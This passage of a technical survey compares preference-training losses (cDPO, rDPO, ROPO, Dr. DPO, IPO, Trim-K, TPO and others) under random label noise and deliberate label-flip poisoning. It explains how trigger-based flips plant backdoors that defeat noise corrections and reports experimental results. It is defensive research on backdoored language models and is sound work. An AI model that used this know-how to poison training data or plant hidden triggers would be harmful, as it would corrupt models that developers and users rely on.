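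Human reviewers can't determine whether a comparison is poisoned when the label may be correct and the content itself is the poison. The team then has to use the comparison's source to decide whether to keep it. If the team can't identify the contributor, it can keep the prompts that pass the phrase check, generate new answers or images with a model it trusts, and pay for new labels.

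## Training losses that correct for random labelling errors

Screening leaves false labels in the dataset, and many of them are honest mistakes. A team can change the training loss so that these labels do less harm. Most such losses assume that each label is wrong independently with the same probability ε. This assumption fails when an attacker plants a trigger and flips the label of every example that contains it.

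Random labelling errors shrink the margins that DPO learns but don't reverse them, as long as the error rate ε is below ½. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *ROPO* that if a share p of people prefer an answer, DPO's fitted probability for that answer settles at p + (1 − 2p)ε.

### Mixing each label with its reverse

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the plain DPO loss at margin m. Then ℓ(−m) is the loss the same comparison would have with its label reversed. Two corrections combine these terms:

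conservative DPO loss = (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m)

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced robust DPO (rDPO). The minus sign and divisor in the rDPO loss make its expected value on flipped data equal the plain loss on clean data. The table uses an example pair in which the model puts the truly better answer ahead by 2, with ε = 0.1. "Pull" is the weight of the comparison's gradient, without the factor β.

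| | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, correct label | 0.127 | 0.327 | −0.123 |
| Loss, flipped label | 2.127 | 1.927 | 2.377 |
| Average loss, 9 correct to 1 flipped | 0.327 | 0.487 | 0.127 |
| Pull of a correct label | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Pull of a flipped label | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Average pull towards the truth | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

On average, rDPO recovers the clean loss of 0.127 and the clean pull of 0.12 by pulling harder on every label, including the false ones. This relies on correct labels outnumbering false ones.

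Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the margin m from growing indefinitely. Its loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and above that the gradient pushes the margin back down. This is useful when a model trains for several passes on one label per comparison, because plain DPO would keep widening the margin for every label the model has memorized, even the wrong ones. But cDPO doesn't undo the labelling errors, because on average it has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels at random, which raises the error rate from 10% to 18%. For a pair on which everyone would agree, the fitted margin drops from 2.2 to 1.5.

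The rDPO loss has no lower limit. With ε = 0.1, it turns negative at a margin of about 1.5 and then falls by roughly 0.125 for each further unit. A negative loss is harmless in itself, since only the average has to match the clean loss. But a model flexible enough to memorize individual labels can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening every margin, so rDPO suits large datasets and few training passes.

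As ε approaches one half, the divisor 1 − 2ε approaches zero, which magnifies the effect of chance variation in how many labels are flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for simple models, that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the true preferences, so no loss can recover them.

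In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, to finish film reviews positively. They used 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The correction also worked on a separate reward model, where the scores after PPO were 0.94 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with the uncorrected loss. The set-up favoured correction, because each review could appear in three comparisons and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

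### Losses that do not need the error rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know ε. They call a loss L symmetric if L(m) + L(−m) is the same number K at every margin. Under random flips, the expected loss is then

(1 − ε)·L(m) + ε·L(−m) = (1 − 2ε)·L(m) + εK.

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. The DPO loss isn't symmetric, but these two are:

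sigmoid loss = σ(−m)

ramp loss = min( 1, max( 0, ½ − m/2 ) ).

The team has to choose only between these shapes and set β, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

Under the sigmoid loss, a comparison with margin m has a gradient weight of σ(m)·σ(−m), which is 0.10 at margins of both 2 and −2. A flipped label at −2 therefore has the same weight as a correct label at 2, whereas under DPO it has about seven times as much. Correct labels that contradict the model lose this extra weight too, so training is slow to fix the model's confident mistakes. The loss also discards the strength of a preference. Given enough data, it turns a 60–40 split among annotators into near-certainty, which makes it a poor choice where the team wants to preserve minority views.

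Nishimori and colleagues also argue that symmetric losses tolerate unequal error rates. Swapping the order of two answers reverses the label, so different error rates for the first and second answers average out to a single rate. This holds when the order is arbitrary, for example when annotators favour the answer on the left but the software shuffles the positions. It can fail when an annotator favours one model's answers regardless of quality, which is the paper's own example. Suppose 60% of people prefer model B's answer to model A's, but annotators switch 40% of the votes for B to A. Only 36% of the labels then favour B, so any of these losses will rank A higher, even though only 24% of the labels are wrong.

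ROPO mixes the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss:

ROPO loss = [ 4α / (1 + α)² ] · ( ℓ(m) + α·σ(−m) ).

The parameter α sets the weight of the sigmoid part. With α = 14, which Liang and colleagues used in their main experiments, a flipped label at margin −2 affects the gradient about 1.5 times as much as a correct one at margin 2, so the loss keeps some of DPO's ability to correct confident mistakes. They tried α values of 6, 14 and 30 and found small differences, with lower values working better for dialogue and higher ones for summaries.

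The full method also removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and Liang and colleagues recommend removing 20%. The model then writes new answers to the removed prompts, and the method adds comparisons in which an original answer is preferred to a new one. They call the filter the most effective part, but in their results for Mistral 7B the new loss improved the win rate more. With 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new answers lowered it to 87.7%. With no added flips, the new loss alone did slightly worse than DPO (89.2% against 90.6%).

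### Allowing for nearby data distributions

Distributionally robust methods treat the dataset as one of many that might have been collected and train with the neighbouring ones in mind. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO after finding that random flips of 10% and 30% hurt DPO and that lowering β did not repair the damage. Its loss is

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log( average of exp( −ℓ(m)/β′ ) ),

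where the average runs over the comparisons in a training batch. The usual robust method prepares for the worst nearby distribution. This formula does the opposite and gives more weight to comparisons with a low loss, which helps because flipped labels tend to have a high one.

The parameter β′ controls how uneven the weights are. A very large β′ reduces Dr. DPO to plain DPO. At β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m), so over a whole dataset Dr. DPO has the same best solution as the sigmoid loss. A sensible starting value is therefore 1, and a team can compare a few others on held-out trusted comparisons.

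DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, does prepare for the worst case, but only for the labels. It needs the share q of annotators who preferred an answer, and it moves that share against whatever the model currently believes:

p̂ = q − √( ρ·q(1 − q) ) if the model favours the answer, and q + √( ρ·q(1 − q) ) if it doesn't

DPO-PRO loss = p̂·ℓ(m) + (1 − p̂)·ℓ(−m).

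Here m is the answer's margin over the other answer, and p̂ stays between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets the size of the shift, and a team can choose it by deciding which votes count as ties. If the shift is large enough to carry p̂ across one half, training drives the margin to zero. This happens when ρ is at least (q − ½)² / ( q(1 − q) ). At ρ = 0.1, every pair with a vote between 35% and 65% becomes a tie. With three labels per pair, a two-to-one vote becomes a tie once ρ reaches 0.125, while a unanimous vote keeps its full weight at any ρ. With one label per pair, q is always 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless the team first softens the labels to values such as 0.95 and 0.05.

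Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small 2024 model, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preferences from a reward model and mixed them with their reverse to simulate flipped labels. Each cell lists the win rate according to the reward model first and according to GPT-4o-mini second.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
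| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO wins on the reward model's measures at every noise level, but at 30% noise both DPO and Dr. DPO beat it. With no noise, plain DPO also did slightly better than DPO-PRO when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. DPO-PRO's lead is clearest at 60% noise, where the labels favour the wrong response on average, so it probably wins there because a cautious method learns the wrong preferences more slowly.

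In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a public health programme. Without noise, plain DPO won 55% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. Noise is unlikely to have raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points, so these results probably vary a lot from run to run.

### Weighting single tokens

All the losses so far treat an answer as a unit. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight each token separately, since a rejected answer can contain good reasoning and a preferred one can contain a mistake. PORT ranks every token in a batch by the probability the model gives it. It then compares the tokens at position t in the two answers and assigns the weight

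w(t) = γ · exp( −ρ·( F⁻(t) − F⁺(t) ) ),

where F⁺(t) and F⁻(t) are the percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. The weight multiplies that position's contribution to the margin. (This ρ has nothing to do with the one in DPO-PRO.) If the model finds the rejected token much more natural than the preferred one, PORT treats the label as less reliable at that position.

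Zhu and colleagues chose ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5 by trying combinations on held-out data. These values keep the weights between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT never comes close to removing a token. A constant weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising β by half, and some of PORT's gain may come from effectively using a larger β.

The theory for PORT does not guarantee an improvement early in training. When every comparison is equally likely to be mislabelled, it guarantees an improvement only if ε exceeds the average of σ(−m) over the clean comparisons. That average is one half at the start, because every margin is zero, so the guarantee applies only after the model has learned to separate most pairs. PORT might still help earlier, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

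### How the losses compare under random flips

The table shows win rates against reference answers, as judged by language models. The references differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The first four rows come from Liang and colleagues, the next two from Nishimori and colleagues, and the last two from Zhu and colleagues.

| Model and data | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Study's own method |
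|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 90.6 | 76.3 | 87.0 | 91.1 (ROPO) |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 (ROPO) |
| Llama 2 7B, Reddit summaries | 0% | 56.8 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 78.8 (ROPO) |
| Llama 2 7B, Reddit summaries | 40% | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 (ROPO) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 63.3 (sigmoid) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 (sigmoid) |
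| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaFarm | 30% | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 67.6 (PORT) |
| Qwen3 4B, AlpacaFarm | 30% | 46.3 | 46.9 | 50.4 | 53.6 (PORT) |

Each study's new method beats the three older losses in that study's tests, so these rows are weak evidence for any particular new loss. The comparisons among the older losses are more informative, because nobody in these studies had a stake in them. Plain DPO did better than rDPO in both of Liang and colleagues' tests without added flips, but with 40% added flips, rDPO was slightly ahead on one dataset and well ahead on the other. Conservative DPO was the least reliable, and scored 24 points below plain DPO on Mistral with 40% added flips.

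Nishimori and colleagues found no advantage for rDPO even when they gave it the true error rate. But the rDPO formula in their appendix has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which would turn it into a rescaled cDPO. If their code has the same error, the result is not evidence for or against rDPO.

ROPO's 22-point lead on Reddit summaries with no added flips is too large to attribute to its loss alone. Nishimori and colleagues tested that loss without ROPO's filter and new answers, and it beat DPO by about 3 points on UltraFeedback. Their own sigmoid loss did about as well as ROPO's with no added flips and 2 points better with 40% of labels flipped. It is also the simplest to use, so it is a reasonable first choice for a team that expects many random errors and doesn't know the rate.

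Real annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are close in quality, so random flips are an easier test than real labelling errors. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of error on Anthropic's harmlessness data at a noise level of 40%. With uniform flips, the share of safe answers was 38% for DPO, 48% for Dr. DPO and 53% for PORT. With errors concentrated on close pairs, DPO stayed at 38%, but Dr. DPO fell to 44% and PORT to 49%.

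### Why plain DPO often holds up

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain when a team doesn't need a correction. They study models trained with DPO, IPO and a related hinge-loss method for a limited number of steps, before the models have memorized their labels. They model each prompt as a point on a sphere, where prompts with opposite correct answers form two clusters.

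If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model misranks almost no new pairs until the labelling error rate ε comes near one half. The required gap between ε and one half shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. If the clusters overlap, accuracy declines much sooner, and the number of comparisons needed to prevent this grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same factor for rDPO, which suggests that it reflects information lost from the labels that a better loss can't recover. As ε approaches one half, the share of misranked pairs rises almost linearly towards 50%.

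Im and Li tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of statements, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs at each rate. The distance between the clusters' centres was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" and 5.1 for statements about wanting to remove safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high until a higher flip rate on the well-separated set. Separation also depends on the model. The distances were 19.5 and 7.2 for an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was the most robust to flipped labels, and 10.3 and 3.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model, which was the least robust.

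A team can measure this distance on trusted comparisons before training and use a corrected loss if the distance is small. The experiments used simple judgements about statements, so their distances don't provide a threshold for long answers.

### Estimating the error rate

Conservative DPO and rDPO need a value for ε, and repeated labels can supply one. If each pair has a true answer and two people err independently at rate ε, they agree with probability A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Solving for ε gives

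ε = ½ · ( 1 − √(2A − 1) ).

Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which gives an ε of about 25%. The sample is small enough that this estimate could easily be off by five percentage points.

This formula counts every difference of opinion as an error. If nobody made mistakes but 75% of people preferred one answer in every pair, two people would agree 62.5% of the time and the formula would again return 25%. Estimates based on agreement between people therefore tend to overstate ε. Showing the same person a pair twice removes stable differences of opinion, but it also misses mistakes the person makes consistently. If people change their minds on 15% of repeats, the formula gives about 8%. Together, the two measurements would give the team a plausible range of 8% to 25% for ε.

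The loss also needs the error rate of the labels used for training. After the three-person vote described earlier, that rate is about 16%, not 25%.

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons should have trusted labels, because labelling errors would make it harder to tell which value works best.

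A wrong estimate does more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose 90% of people prefer an answer, so the correct margin is 2.2, and random errors flip 10% of the labels. With unlimited data, the two losses settle at these margins:

| ε the team chooses | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10% (correct) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | No limit | 0.8 |

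Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates errors only when ε is exactly right. In this example, an estimate that is too low still gives a margin closer to the truth than plain DPO. An estimate that is too high makes the model overconfident, and from 18% upwards rDPO treats all the remaining disagreement as error and widens the margin without limit. A team that estimates ε at 8% to 25% should therefore start rDPO with ε at 8% and raise it only if trusted comparisons show an improvement.

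## Training methods meant for deliberate label flips

Corrections for random errors fail against a trigger because the attacker puts all the false labels on prompts that contain it. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons in which everyone would prefer the refusal, and an attacker flips the labels of all 100 whose prompts contain the trigger. The flip rate is 1% across the dataset but 100% among comparisons with the trigger.

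Using rDPO with ε set to the correct average of 1% would make this attack slightly stronger. Each false label would start with a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.50 under plain DPO, and nothing would limit the harmful answer's margin. Conservative DPO would stop at a margin of 4.6, which is still a 99% preference for the harmful answer. rDPO would correct this group's labels only at ε = 1, which reverses every label. A team would have to know the trigger to apply that value to this group alone, because applying it to the whole dataset would reverse 9,900 correct labels.

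Losses that don't require a known error rate also fail against triggered label flips. A symmetric loss multiplies the clean loss by 1 − 2ε, which is −1 in the triggered group, where every label is flipped, so training on that group favors the worst answer. Dr. DPO gives more weight to comparisons with a low loss, and the triggered comparisons soon have a low loss because their labels all agree with one another.

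A better formula can't solve this, because honest data also contains phrases that reverse the usual preference. People usually prefer a fuller answer, but not when the prompt says "in one sentence", and a model should learn this exception even if only 100 prompts contain the phrase. A training method that uses only the comparisons can't learn this exception while ignoring one that an attacker planted. It can limit how far any one label moves the model, or reduce the influence of the comparisons that could do the most harm.

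### Five losses against the same backdoor

*PoisonBench* tested five losses on Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's data. One attack aimed to make the model less helpful, and another aimed to make it less harmless. In both, the attacker swapped labels and added a trigger to the prompts. The table shows how many points the poisoned model's score fell with the trigger. The last column shows how far the score moved, in either direction, without it.

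| Loss | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Average change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 11.6 |

rDPO, which corrects for random flips, made little difference. It reduced the damage by 1.4 points on average, and on helpfulness it did slightly worse than plain DPO. SimPO and SLiC-HF also stayed within three points of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, while SLiC-HF stops widening the gap between two answers once it is large enough.

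Only IPO stood out. Its loss is

IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²,

where h is the DPO margin divided by β, and τ sets the target. If a share p of labels favours an answer, h settles at (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 and unanimous labels, h stops at 5, which makes the preferred answer about 148 times as likely as before, relative to the rejected one. DPO has no stopping point for unanimous labels. A DPO margin of 4 at β = 0.1 already corresponds to an h of 40.

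The researchers suspect that IPO did best partly because this limit reduces overfitting. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their standard DPO runs lasted only a single pass, in which DPO overfits less. The limit also can't change which answer training favors. The labels in a triggered group all agree, so IPO moves the model all the way to its target in the attacker's direction.

IPO also has a drawback on prompts without the trigger, where the poisoned model's helpfulness differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. The measure doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, but some of the damage may have spread to ordinary prompts. That would make the attack easier to notice but would not make the model safer.

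### Ranking comparisons by the harm a flip could do

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes Trim-K, which limits the damage from flipped labels without trying to identify them. Trim-K relies on the simple model described earlier, in which flipping a label always shifts the comparison's gradient by the same amount, βv, where v is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's.

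A team can therefore calculate the largest effect of every possible flip before training:

1. Compute the features of both answers in each comparison.
2. Give the comparison the score s = β‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.
3. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and remove the K comparisons with the highest scores.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the rest.

Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the ranking. Once the features exist, the ranking takes little compute because the team scores and sorts the comparisons only once.

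Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but gives the one at rank r, for ranks up to K, the weight

exp( −(K + 1 − r) / T ).

Comparisons ranked after the top K keep a weight of 1. A small T makes the method behave like Trim-K, and a large T makes it behave like plain DPO. In most of the experiments, T is 5K/12. For K = 212, this gives a weight of 0.09 to the top-ranked comparison, 0.30 to the one at rank 106, and 0.99 to the one at rank 212.

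The ranking depends on how different two answers are and ignores triggers. If 212 comparisons in harmless-base were chosen at random and flipped, removing the 212 with the highest scores would catch about one of them. It would probably catch more if the attacker picked pairs with wide margins, since those pairs tend to have large differences in features. Adding a trigger to a prompt also changes the features, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover that attack.

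### What the guarantee covers

The theorem compares the gradient of the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient that the full dataset would give if every label were correct. It assumes fixed features no longer than 1, and at most K flips. It also confines the model's parameters to a limited region around the reference model. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores, δ the next highest score, and N the number of comparisons. The difference between the two gradients is then never larger than

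(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term is the clean bias, the error from discarding honest comparisons. The second is the effect of flips that trimming does not remove. Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N.

No score can exceed 2β, so the clean bias is at most 4βK/N. For harmless-base, with K = 212 and β = 0.1, the largest possible values are:

| Quantity | Largest value |
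|---|---|
| Clean bias | 0.0020 |
| Surviving flips | 0.0010 |
| Full bound with Trim-K | 0.0030 |
| Worst shift with no defence | 0.0010 |

The bound with the defence is three times the worst case without it. Other scores would change the ratio, but the bound still couldn't fall below that worst case, because its first term already contains S/N and the other terms are zero or positive. The corresponding bound for Soft-Trim-K can't fall below S/N either. So the theorem proves that the damage has a limit, but not that trimming is better than doing nothing. The researchers note that it does not rank the methods.

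Trimming can still help on some datasets. Suppose the 212 highest scores are all 0.2 and the next is 0.05. Flips that survive trimming could then shift the gradient by only 0.00025. The worst case without a defense is 0.0010, so trimming would improve on it if the actual clean bias were below about 0.00075. But the team can't measure the actual clean bias because it doesn't have correct labels.

A second theorem uses the gradient bound to limit how far the trained parameters can end up from those of clean DPO. It assumes full-batch gradient descent and enough variety in the remaining data to determine every parameter that training changes. The limit is the gradient bound divided by κ, the smallest curvature of the loss in the region. With the 384 features used in the main experiments and the harmless-base numbers above, the limit is at least 115 whatever the scores are. Two sets of parameters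 that far apart could give the same comparison margins that differ by up to 23, which is more than enough to reverse the comparison.

### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes. The researchers trained one weight for each of 384 features from a small, frozen text encoder and did not fine-tune a language model. The encoder read at most 256 tokens of prompt and answer together. In 22% of the comparisons it gave both answers the same features, probably because a long prompt had used up the limit.

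They flipped 30% of the labels, a rate they describe as a severe stress test, and gave the true rate to each method that needed it. The flips were random, placed on the comparisons with the highest scores, or chosen to drive the model towards the opposite of what clean training would teach. The table shows how far each model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers were from those of clean DPO, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when they match. "With penalty" means the loss also penalizes the squared distance from the reference model's parameters.

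| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
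| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was by far the best method against random flips, but against targeted flips at the same rate, its result was nearly four times as far from clean training as plain DPO's. Its correction gives every label more influence, which backfired here because the false labels were coordinated. Dr. DPO did about as badly. rDPO with a high ε is therefore a poor precaution for a team that suspects deliberate flips.

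Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. The remaining shortfall of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data. Against targeted flips, Trim-K did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the false labels and also discarded many honest comparisons that opposed them.

The penalty provided most of the protection against targeted flips. Without any trimming, it cut the distance to clean DPO from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced the distance by a further 9%. Removing the same number of comparisons at random gave about 0.127, so the ranking does help. WDPO, a method for preferences that change between training and use, did best against targeted flips, but its distance to clean DPO was almost as large when there was no attack.

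The results differ at lower poisoning rates. The researchers repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, this time measuring the distance over only two candidate answers.

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
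| Anthropic | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

The penalty did more harm than the attack when 5% of the labels were flipped. Few attackers could supply even that many false labels, so a team using the penalty would nearly always accept a worse model for protection it rarely needed. A weaker penalty might be a better compromise at low flip rates, but the experiment used only one strength.

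K is also hard to choose. If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and a higher K discards more honest data. With 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose the K for each method that brought it closest to a cleanly trained model. For Trim-K without the penalty, that K was zero in eight of nine runs, which means no trimming. In practice, a team wouldn't have the clean model, so it couldn't choose K this way.

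The shift is no longer fixed once the features can change, as they do when a team fine-tunes a whole language model. The researchers tested a small step toward full fine-tuning, using a network of eight hidden units on top of frozen features. With 30% targeted flips, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps improved the last figure to 0.106. Each recomputation for a full language model would require a separate gradient calculation for every comparison, and nobody has shown that the ranking would still be useful.

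Removing data may work better when the data is ranked partly by answer quality. *PoisonBench* kept only the tenth of UltraFeedback that a filter rated best for following instructions. With the trigger present, the loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8B fell from 48 points to 8. But keeping a random tenth would also have cut the number of poisoned comparisons from 3,098 to about 310. *PoisonBench* did not include this control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filter's ranking.

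### Limiting the margin

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, start from a different kind of worst case. Their method supposes that up to a share ρ of the preference behind each label could be the reverse of what the dataset records, and trains against the most damaging possibility. Reversing a label with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, so the result is

TPO preference loss = −log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

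For ρ below one half, this loss is lowest at a margin of m = log( (1 − ρ)/ρ ), which is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05 and 4.6 for ρ = 0.01. For ρ of one half or above, it is lowest at a margin of zero.

The formula is identical to conservative DPO with ε = ρ at positive margins and to plain DPO at negative margins. It therefore limits the model's confidence without weakening the training signal from pairs that the model still ranks against their labels. If every label in a group is false, the model still learns to prefer the harmful answer, but only up to that confidence limit.

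The full method also makes small changes to each prompt's numerical representation, in whatever direction raises the loss most, so that the model depends less on exact wording. Finally, it gives more weight to groups of comparisons with a high loss, which might backfire under attack because a group of false labels also starts with a high loss.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on Llama 3.2 1B by flipping training labels and measuring how often the model ranked clean test pairs correctly. All the methods got worse as the poisoning rate rose. With random flips, rDPO was best, while TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the widest margins, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO was best at higher ones.

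This helps explain why Dr. DPO did badly against 30% targeted flips in the trimming experiments. At its usual setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO weights each comparison in proportion to σ(m). When few labels are false, the correct ones determine what the model learns, and a false label at a margin of −4 gets about a fiftieth of the weight of a correct one at +4. Once there are enough false labels for the model to learn them, the weights reverse, and the correct labels that contradict them get little weight.

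TPO appears to sacrifice little accuracy on unpoisoned data, where a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 86.95% of pairs correctly with TPO, 86.87% with DPO and 84.81% with Dr. DPO. The poisoning tests used no trigger and measured rankings instead of written answers. They are evidence that TPO defends against broad attacks on a model's preferences, but they don't show whether it defends against a backdoor.

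### When no set of flips can succeed

The simple model with fixed features also allows a different kind of guarantee, a proof that an attacker with K flips can't reach a particular goal. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives two such certificates. As in the lower bound on flips, ‖g‖ is the strength with which the honest labels pull against the attacker's target model, and r is the part of that pull the attacker can leave uncancelled. No K flips can succeed if either of these holds:

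‖g‖ − r > √K · ‖V‖

(‖g‖ − r)² > B² · ( K + c·K(K − 1) ).

B is the length of the largest shift that a single flip can cause. c measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for shifts at right angles to 1 for parallel ones. ‖V‖, the spectral norm of the matrix of all shifts, measures how strongly the shifts add up along a single direction.

The second certificate improves on the earlier lower bound by taking directions into account. K parallel shifts can add up to a length of KB, but K shifts at right angles reach only √K·B. In the earlier invented example, ‖g‖ was 40 and β was 0.1, so B is at most 0.2. With r = 0, the certificate rules out these numbers of flips:

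| Similarity c | Largest number of flips ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 282 |
| 0.2 | 445 |
| 0 | 39,999 |

Real datasets will tend to be near the top of this table because c depends only on the most similar pair of comparisons, so one near-duplicate is enough to bring it close to 1. A team could remove near-duplicates first, which would also deprive attackers of easy targets.

The first certificate is less sensitive to a single duplicate, but it weakens if many answer pairs differ in the same way, for example in length. Suppose harmless-base had 42,537 shifts of length 0.1. The certificate would rule out about 15,400 flips in the same example if the shifts were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, but only three if they were all parallel.

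The targeted attacks on the three datasets suggest that it is hard to reverse a model's preferences completely. Flipping 5% of the labels left about 70% of the honest labels' pull on the model, and flipping 30% still left 10–17%. The method of choosing flips was not guaranteed to find the best set, so a better attack might still succeed. The results are consistent with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that a general decline in safety required poisoning 25% of the data.

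Each certificate applies only to one target model and those close to it, but an attacker planting a jailbreak would accept any of a vast number of models that obey the trigger. The training data may also do very little to counter the backdoor. If the trigger phrase appears in only 100 prompts, most of the training signal against the backdoor comes from the correct labels on those prompts, and an attacker who controls those labels can flip them all.

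## Splitting the data and combining several reward models

False labels that pass every filter can affect a language model trained with PPO only by corrupting the reward model. Training several reward models and combining their scores makes this harder, but the protection depends on whether the models share training data.

Suppose five reward models train on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. Each model's error comes partly from chance and partly from the data. If the chance errors are independent, averaging the five scores cuts the variance due to chance to a fifth but leaves the error from the data unchanged. A backdoor comes from the data, so every model can learn it. Rando and Tramèr's 7B and 13B reward models learned the backdoor about equally well from data with 5% poison, so averaging the two would have done almost nothing to weaken it.

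Partitioned training gives each reward model a separate share of the comparisons. A false comparison can then affect only one model, and the others can outvote that model.

### Deep partition aggregation

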